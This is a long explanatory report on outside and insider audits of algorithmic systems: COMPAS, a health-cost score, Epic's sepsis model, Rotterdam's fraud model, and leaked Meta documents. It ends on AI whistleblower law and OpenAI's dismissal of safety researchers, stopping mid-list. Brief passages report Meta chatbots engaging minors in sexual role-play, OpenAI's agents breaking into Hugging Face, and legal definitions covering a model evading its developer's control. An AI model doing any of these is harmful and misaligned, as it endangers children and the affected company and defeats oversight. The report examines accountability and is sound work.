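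There is also a good argument against using false positive rates to judge whether a tool is fair. A false positive rate depends on who is in the group as well as on how the tool treats them. Suppose police in Broward began arresting large numbers of Black residents who posed little risk. Most would get low scores and would not reoffend, so the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall, even though no existing defendant's score had changed and the policing had arguably become less fair. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues on philosophical grounds against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all, and questions the assumption that the "tradeoff" is between two things that both matter.

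Calibration is also a weak test here because everyone in this dispute counted arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites federal figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as "did not reoffend" may have reoffended without getting caught. If police catch Black offenders more readily than white ones, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing. A score could then predict arrest equally well for both groups and still exaggerate how much more often Black defendants commit crimes. The same proxy-target problem undermines Northpointe's evidence at least as much as ProPublica's.

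### An error that the critics missed

Northpointe, Flores and colleagues, and many academics reanalysed ProPublica's files without noticing that they included people who should have been excluded. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the problem by plotting defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment.

The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people assessed by 1 April 2014 could be followed for two years. ProPublica applied that limit to people who did not reoffend, but it kept anyone who reoffended within two years, regardless of when they were assessed. As a result, its data included 998 people assessed after the cut-off, all of whom had reoffended. Removing them lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

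| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting the error cannot change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the error added only reoffenders. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra reoffenders happened to have much the same mix of scores as the others. ProPublica's central finding about race therefore stands. However, ProPublica also reported that 61% of the people COMPAS deemed likely to reoffend had done so, and the corrected figure is 52%, so COMPAS flags were wrong more often than either side had believed.

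The correction also doesn't resolve the conflict between the two standards. With the corrected numbers, the odds of reoffending are about 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, a slightly larger ratio than before.

Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data and code. Even so, finding it took three years, and in that time the files became perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness.

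### What the reporters needed

ProPublica never ran COMPAS or chose its inputs, so in one respect it had less than black-box access. It relied on the defendants' later records, which existed because courts and jails log arrests. The reporters could get the scores because a sheriff's office is a public body under Florida law and had a duty to release them. A bank or an employer using similar scoring software would have had no such duty.

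The method is also slow, because a prediction about the next two years takes two years to check. The earliest scores in the data were more than three years old when the story appeared in May 2016. Any fault would have kept affecting defendants in the meantime.

Reporting also adds material that a statistical audit would not contain. The hearing in Zilly's case is evidence that a score changed a sentence, which error rates alone cannot establish. The evidence of a disparity, however, is in the totals in the table above, and comparisons of individual defendants prove less than they seem to. Angwin and colleagues open with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who scored 8 after taking a child's bicycle and scooter and had no new charges in the next two years, and Vernon Prater, a white man with convictions for armed robbery who scored 3 and later went to prison for a large theft. Judging by the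 table, such pairs are easy to find, but it also includes 349 white defendants who were flagged and did not reoffend, and 532 Black defendants who were not flagged and did, so a reporter could have found pairs that point the other way.

Those totals proved that the disparity existed, but not whether it was a fault in COMPAS. That depends partly on what courts owe to people who will not reoffend and partly on how far arrests reflect crime, and the Broward records can't settle either question. Seeing the formula would have helped with narrower questions, such as how age affected the scores. Northpointe described the formula's basics to ProPublica only the day before publication and withheld the calculations. But full disclosure would not have ended the argument, because the identity holds for any formula.

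### Risk scores since 2016

The three face-analysis companies in Gender Shades released new versions within months, but Northpointe did not accept that its product, COMPAS, had the alleged fault. The company, trading as equivant, was still defending COMPAS in 2018, when *Science Advances* published a study by Dressel and Farid. The study found that people with no training in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS did. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the study had misdescribed the product, because most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* interprets the same results as a success for the algorithm, saying that it beat individual lay people and matched a group of 20.

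Outsiders still have few public datasets that include both individual scores and outcomes, and many newer tools are proprietary. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) therefore uses the Broward files. It notes that validation studies often report AUC but not how often a "high-risk" label is correct, as was the case before 2016. The omission matters a great deal for rare outcomes such as violence. ProPublica had found that only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged for violence had a new arrest for a violent crime. In a worked example, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* supposes that two groups have the same 3% rate of violence, but heavier policing has given more of the non-violent people in one group the characteristics that the tool treats as risk factors. The label is correct more than half the time in the less-policed group and 11% of the time in the other.

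The EU's AI Act classifies software that assesses the risk of reoffending as high-risk. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies one such tool, RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and examines a problem that comparisons between racial groups would miss. Several models can be about equally accurate overall yet disagree about a particular prisoner, whose risk level then depends on which model the developers happened to choose.

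ProPublica has since investigated a risk score in Louisiana. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *ШІ вирішуватиме, у яких умовах тримати ув’язнених* (2026), ProPublica found that a blind 70-year-old man in a wheelchair, with no disciplinary record, had automatically lost his eligibility for parole because the system rated him a moderate risk. In Broward, by contrast, a judge could disregard a risk score.

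The newest American example is in Michigan, where the prison service planned to start testing a new way of assigning prisoners to security levels on 1 December 2026. Recidiviz, a technology non-profit, helped to develop it. Officials expect predictions of violence to become about 30% more accurate, but Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, found no explanation of that figure in the state's announcement. Knutsson (2026), in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*, reports that Recidiviz says the scoring follows fixed rules and does not use AI to classify prisoners. The distinction makes little difference to whether the scores are fair, because the identity also applies to fixed rules. To repeat ProPublica's test, an outsider would need each prisoner's race, old and new security levels, and later record of violence, which the pilot has only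 just begun to generate.

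## Audits by outsiders who hold the system's own data

A hospital that uses a commercial risk score already holds most of the kind of data that ProPublica's reporters had to piece together from court and jail records. Its files contain each patient's score, the data behind it and how ill the patient turned out to be. Researchers from outside the company that made the software can work with the hospital to compare the score's predictions with several outcomes, including ones the company never looked at.

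### A score that predicted spending instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as time with dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and used its records from 2013 to 2015, which covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

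At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. These counts depend on doctors having diagnosed the conditions, but test results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

To measure the gap's effect on selection, the researchers simulated a score without it. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the gap was, but it doesn't predict what a better score would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no score can predict perfectly.

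A disparity like this could have many causes. Here the researchers could look for the cause, because they knew what went into the score and what it predicted. The software did not use race. It took a year of insurance claims and predicted the patient's total medical costs for the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. If R is the score, C is the cost and H is the number of chronic conditions, then on average

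E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white].

Both can be true because care for Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than care for equally ill White patients. The paper suggests reasons such as difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested this explanation by training three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

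| What the model predicts | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target alone nearly doubled the Black share of the group. An auditor who could only test the product on invented patients might have suspected this but could not have run the experiment. The result also suggested a fairly simple repair, since the developer could keep its data and methods and change only the target.

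The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. The company then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients from across the country and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The company's replication is valuable because the hospital's records were confidential. The researchers could publish only a synthetic version, so nobody could recheck the original files as Barenstein had rechecked ProPublica's. However, the 84% reduction comes from a trial of the new target, and the researchers could say only that they hoped to see improvements in a future version of the product.

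The paper did not name the product, but New York's regulators identified it as Impact Pro in a letter to UnitedHealth Group, quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They told the company to show that the software did not discriminate, or to stop using it. UnitedHealth said it appreciated the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The model did predict cost accurately, but judging it by that accuracy had hidden the fault.

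The company added that the algorithm was "just one of many data elements", according to a fuller copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. At the hospital, though, doctors' judgement had made little difference to the proportion of enrolled patients who were Black. It was 19.2%, and random selection within each score band would have produced 18.3%. The difference was not statistically significant.

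### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Impact Pro accurately predicted a poorly chosen target, but the Epic Sepsis Model appears to have had the more basic problem of predicting its target poorly. Epic Systems, which has about 41% of the US inpatient market for electronic health records, sold the model to hospitals as an early warning of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The software gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

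In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They wrote that "no independent validations have been published to date" (quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*).

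The model ranked patients poorly, with an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Epic's documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*). At an alert threshold Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still flagged 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. Doctors gave antibiotics promptly anyway in all but 183 of the 843 cases it caught.

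Part of the gap between the two AUC figures probably comes from how each side defined sepsis. The Michigan team used diagnostic criteria from US health agencies, whereas Epic's definition relied on treatment and care, according to NHLBI, a US government research institute. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the score could rise because of the doctor's suspicion and still count as a successful prediction.

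In July 2021, a month after the study appeared, the health news site STAT published its own investigation. Employees at several major health systems told STAT that the model routinely failed to identify sepsis in advance and often gave false alarms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Some hospitals had seen benefits, but only after refining the model for at least a year. STAT also found that Epic had paid hospitals up to $1 million to use its algorithms (Mind Matters, 2021). Epic's customers were the outsiders best placed to test its software, and these payments gave some of them a reason to adopt it before testing it.

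Epic (2021) responded that September by publicising an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. This is compatible with the Michigan result, because a hospital that organises its staff well around an alert may treat some patients sooner even if the alert misses most cases. A hospital that simply switches the software on may not see the same benefit.

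In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it, according to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic also adopted a widely used definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. A spokesperson said Sepsis-3 "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. But Sepsis-3 was published in 2016, two years before Epic released that model.

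### Later tests of the sepsis model

Other hospitals' data supported the Michigan result. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the original model, covering 922,754 hospital stays, and got an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, so a good result at one hospital is a poor guide to how the model will perform at another. However, Epic's own figure was close to the pooled result for its deterioration index, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care. Epic had reported an AUC of about 0.80, and the pooled AUC was 0.79.

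The new version of Epic's sepsis model performs better than the old one, but false alarms are still common. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUCs were between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's claim of 0.83 to 0.86, while the old version's were between 0.65 and 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

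Even the 60% figure leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count. The researchers excluded them because the model is unreliable in that hour without a count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught there to about 42%.

How researchers define and count sepsis also changes the score. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The same predictions had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. That spread of 0.09 is smaller than the original gap of at least 0.13 between Epic's figures and Michigan's, which suggests that definitions alone may not explain the gap. The spread is only a rough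 guide, because it comes from a different model.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of scoring the new version at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. Using each patient's highest relevant score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. Judging the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a doctor experiences, gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one. These hospitals had not trained the model on their own data, which may help explain the low AUC. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for a locally trained model when they judged individual predictions over an eight-hour window.

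Many hospitals have not switched. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original model.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Reporters have also obtained a model itself. In 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published an analysis of a model that Rotterdam had used to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The city had built it with help from the consultancy Accenture. Between 2017 and 2021, the model scored some 30,000 recipients from 0 to 1, using 315 pieces of information about each, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in a typical year.

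Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that it took nearly two years to get the material. They obtained the source code, a list of the variables and internal evaluations through public records requests, and the city later handed over the trained model. Citing privacy, the city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found the real data, without names or postcodes, in the code behind the charts. The city confirmed that "this should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data.

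These files revealed things that a list of scores would not. The source code included a test for whether the model flagged too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. The inputs included case workers' comments on people's appearance. Age had by far the most influence on the score, and the model gave young people higher scores. Yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample as large as the full training set would have had about 880.

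Because the reporters had the model, they could also isolate the effect of a single characteristic. Women's scores in the training data were on average only 0.01 higher than men's. The reporters made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a woman in one and as a man in the other, and ran both through the model. The difference grew to almost 0.02, so other characteristics had been hiding part of the effect of sex. In this test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high risk. The same method showed that speaking poor Dutch more than doubled a person's chance of being flagged.

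The city withheld the record of which people in the training data had committed fraud. Without it, the reporters could not tell whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. ProPublica had the opposite problem in Broward County, where it had people's later records but not the formula.

Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results, according to a version of the *WIRED* story published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city had changed the variables four times before giving up on the model. It accepted the reporters' overall findings and said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. The reporters added a public explanation of how the bias worked, which other cities with similar software could use.

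### Why access depends on customers and public bodies

In all three cases, someone other than the software's developer held the records. Obermeyer and colleagues did not need the manufacturer's permission, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model because their own health system ran it and kept the patients' records.

Few customers test these systems on their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. Testing requires statisticians, usable data and managers willing to publish bad results about software they chose, which is why much of the evidence on Epic's model comes from large academic health systems. A small hospital cannot safely rely on their results, because accuracy varies so much from place to place.

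Public bodies may have a legal duty to disclose information, but reporters often get less than they need. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries, and of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam provided this level of access. Even then, the city released the training data by mistake. Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

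Outsiders cannot do this kind of audit when a company keeps both the system and its records to itself, as AI developers do with models they use only internally. The evidence is then visible mostly to the company's own staff.

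## What insiders and leaked documents reveal

The internal material that AI company employees disclose usually concerns a fault that someone at the company has already noticed and often measured. The company can't easily dismiss figures that its own researchers produced, although it can dispute what they mean. The main difficulties are getting the evidence out and then getting someone to act on it.

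### Facebook's internal research

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on misinformation. She left in May 2021 after copying tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, many of them from a company forum where most employees could read one another's research. She gave them to Congress, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what US companies tell investors, and to *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing its series *The Facebook Files* that September.

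Facebook's public reports gave a "proactive rate", the share of removed hate speech that its AI had found before any user complained. In 2021 this was about 97%. Staff estimated in internal documents that the company was removing only 3% to 5% of hate speech, measured by views.

Both figures can be right. Suppose there are 1,000 equally popular hateful posts, and the company removes 40, of which its software found 39 first. The proactive rate is 39/40, or 97.5%, but the company has removed only 40/1,000, or 4%, of the hateful posts. If the number of hateful posts it missed doubled, the proactive rate would not change.

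Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for this work, replied that removals were the wrong thing to count, because Facebook also showed doubtful posts to fewer people. He preferred prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech, which was about 0.05% and had fallen by almost half in three quarters. Prevalence is a better measure than the proactive rate because it rises when the software misses more hate speech. But it is an average, so it can hide heavy abuse of a small group.

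The documents on Facebook's news feed describe a proxy target. In January 2018, after people had been commenting and posting less, the company began to favour posts likely to produce what it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). According to the *Journal*, a like was worth one point, a reaction such as an angry face five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Without those adjustments, a post with 100 likes and two substantial comments would score 160, while a post with 20 likes, 10 angry faces and 10 substantial comments from people arguing would score 370.

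Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new system rewarded. Political parties in Europe complained to the company that they now had to attack their opponents to be seen. One party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. MSI didn't show any of these problems because it counted arguments as interaction.

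Facebook staff proposed giving less weight to predicted reshares. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg agreed to this for political and health content but, according to an April 2020 memo, would not extend it to other content if there was a "material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or "meaningful social interactions", was the same metric that had hidden the problem. *The Washington Post* reported that when Facebook made a smaller change in September 2020, cutting the weight of the angry reaction to zero, people saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. This suggests that the concern about reducing activity was overdone.

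Zuckerberg called it illogical to suggest that Facebook pushed content that made people angry for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it. The company also said that political divisions in the United States had been growing long before it existed. The best evidence on whether Facebook contributes to those divisions came later, from experiments that academics ran with the company, by then renamed Meta. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which some users got a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change.

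This weakens the claim that the ranking system polarised its users, but it doesn't contradict the complaint from Poland, which was about what parties chose to post. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people gives a party no reason to change what it posts.

### How strong the research on teenagers was

The findings about Instagram, which Facebook owns, got the most attention. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Another presentation reported that among teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American ones traced them to Instagram.

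Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, published a rebuttal within two weeks. The one-in-three figure covered only girls who already said they had problems with body image, and most of those girls said Instagram had made no difference or had helped. For 11 of the 12 difficulties in one survey, including loneliness and anxiety, teenage girls who had the difficulty were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. In the survey on suicidal thoughts, about 1% of all the teenagers linked such thoughts to Instagram. Some of the work drew on only 40 teenagers.

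Raychoudhury was right about the denominators, and the slide's wording was careless. But her reply also has a weakness, because "helped" and "hurt" both rest on teenagers' opinions about what caused their feelings. The surveys had no comparison group, so they couldn't establish whether Instagram had harmed or helped anyone, but they gave the company a good reason to run an experiment.

In 2020, Meta ran a study on Facebook called Project Mercury, which is described in court filings that became public in November 2025 in a lawsuit by US school districts. According to Reuters, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the work. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed. People who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better just because they know they have given it up.

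That is a real difficulty with this kind of experiment. But *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), a study by independent economists, used a similar design and reported a small improvement in well-being. Meta could have published its results too, with the same caveat.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to advise Instagram, told the Senate in 2023 about a different internal survey, from 2021, in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances there in the previous week. Meta's public reports, which counted how often people viewed content that broke its rules, gave far smaller numbers. An unwanted message to a child may break no rule that the software checks. Meta replied that surveys like this had led it to create new features, such as warnings to people about to post hurtful comments.

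### Meta's later research rules and its chatbot standards

In September 2025, four current and former employees gave Congress documents that they said showed Meta suppressing research on children's safety. *The Washington Post* reported that the company had changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures began. Meta suggested that researchers involve lawyers, whose communications a company can often keep out of court, or describe their findings more vaguely. Jason Sattizahn, who had studied Meta's virtual-reality products, said a manager had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a German teenager described adults propositioning his younger brother.

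Meta said the employees had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law required it to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. The number of approved studies doesn't address the allegation, which was about what researchers could ask and write down. If the employees are right, the 2021 leak led to restrictions that left less evidence for later insiders to find.

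Leaked rules can be as informative as leaked research. In April 2025 the *Journal* reported on hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots. Some of the chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured. Testers with black-box access could show what the chatbots did, but could not tell whether the behavior was a lapse or company policy.

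Much better evidence about the policy came that August, when Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published details of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages. It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed them to give false information if they acknowledged that it was untrue, and to write arguments that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

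If testers had scored a chatbot against these standards, a flirtatious reply to a child would have passed. More testing would not have revealed the fault, because the standards themselves defined a correct answer wrongly.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, calling them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". It had not changed some of the other passages that Reuters raised. Later that month it said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. The document doesn't show how often chatbots behaved in the ways it allowed. Still, Meta corrected the rules within days, much faster than it had dealt with the MSI findings, perhaps because nobody disputed what the text meant.

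### What staff at frontier AI companies have disclosed

At frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, the first major disclosures by insiders concerned the agreements that kept them quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who would not sign, risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. The company then released former staff from the promise.

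Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* the following month. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risk, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to build a culture that tolerates criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), but a company-run hotline does not meet the request for an independent recipient.

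In July 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements could deter staff from talking to regulators. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the number of staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16, and described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks. In September 2026, The Information reported security concerns about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and publicly warned about the direction of the technology. Senators then began work on a bipartisan safety bill, largely because of that resignation, according to Semafor sources cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms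 and beyond*.

These people mostly disclosed contracts, staffing, broken procedures and their own judgement of the risk. None of them published a collection of internal measurements comparable to Haugen's. One innocent explanation is that some frontier companies publish a fair amount of unflattering research themselves. Another is that many of the dangers staff worry about have not happened yet, so there may be little to measure. But fear and secrecy would also keep such measurements from coming out, and outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart.

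### What the law protects

Haugen told the SEC that Facebook had misled its investors. She had to frame her complaint that way because US law protects people only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and promoting angry posts is not illegal. The problem is worse in AI safety, where a developer can take a serious risk without breaking any law. Two newer sets of rules and one American proposal are meant to address this.

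| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Reporting channel open since November 2025, legal protection since 2 August 2026 | Proposed in May 2025 |
| Who is covered | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors, current and former |
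| Which concerns | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Who may be told | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and some colleagues | The employer, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues able to act |

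SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines those risks narrowly. A frontier model must risk contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain types, such as a cyberattack without human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The law also covers reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself, for example by making false statements about catastrophic risk, although Sayidali and colleagues describe catastrophic risk as the only ground for protection. The second ground may prove more useful, since an employee can often document a false statement more easily than the risk of a future disaster.

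Neither ground would have covered the Meta disclosures, in which the harm reached people one at a time. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on the status of their report. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards. An earlier draft had included contractors. An engineer outside the safety teams who discovers a dangerous fault has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

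The European channel is a website run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. People who work with a model's developer can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The EU's whistleblower directive adds protection from retaliation. Unlike the American laws, it can also protect someone who goes to the press, if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the concern must still involve a breach of EU rules. The directive may also be of little help to someone in San Francisco, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, because US law governs dismissals there.

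The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* goes furthest on the main problem. Its definition of an "AI violation" includes

> any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger

to public safety, public health or national security. No law need have been broken, and a reasonable belief is enough. Someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to a federal court, with a jury, if there was no decision within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or to force the dispute into private arbitration, which deals directly with agreements like OpenAI's.

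The bill's definition of an artificial system is less clear. It excludes any "common commercial product" in which AI is embedded, such as a word processor, and a company could argue that this covers a social network's feed.

The bill has moved slowly. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. His office announced in *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had backed it, but LegisLetter's *S. 1792* page, as updated in June 2026, listed no action after the bill's referral to committee. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The amendment was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues called it the bill's best chance of a vote. Using the Hugging Face break-in as an example, they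 write that it is unclear whether any existing US law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the danger and told a government body.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that was examining it from outside with Redwood Research. Wang was a programme manager.

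OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later said it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it gave no details of the violations.

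The three answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they were the source of The Information's article about Astra, which they say damaged their own work. That work concerned monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. They also address the allegations that they had heard:

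- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter's answer is that he tried to follow the company's policies for the investigation, which it was still writing as the work went on.
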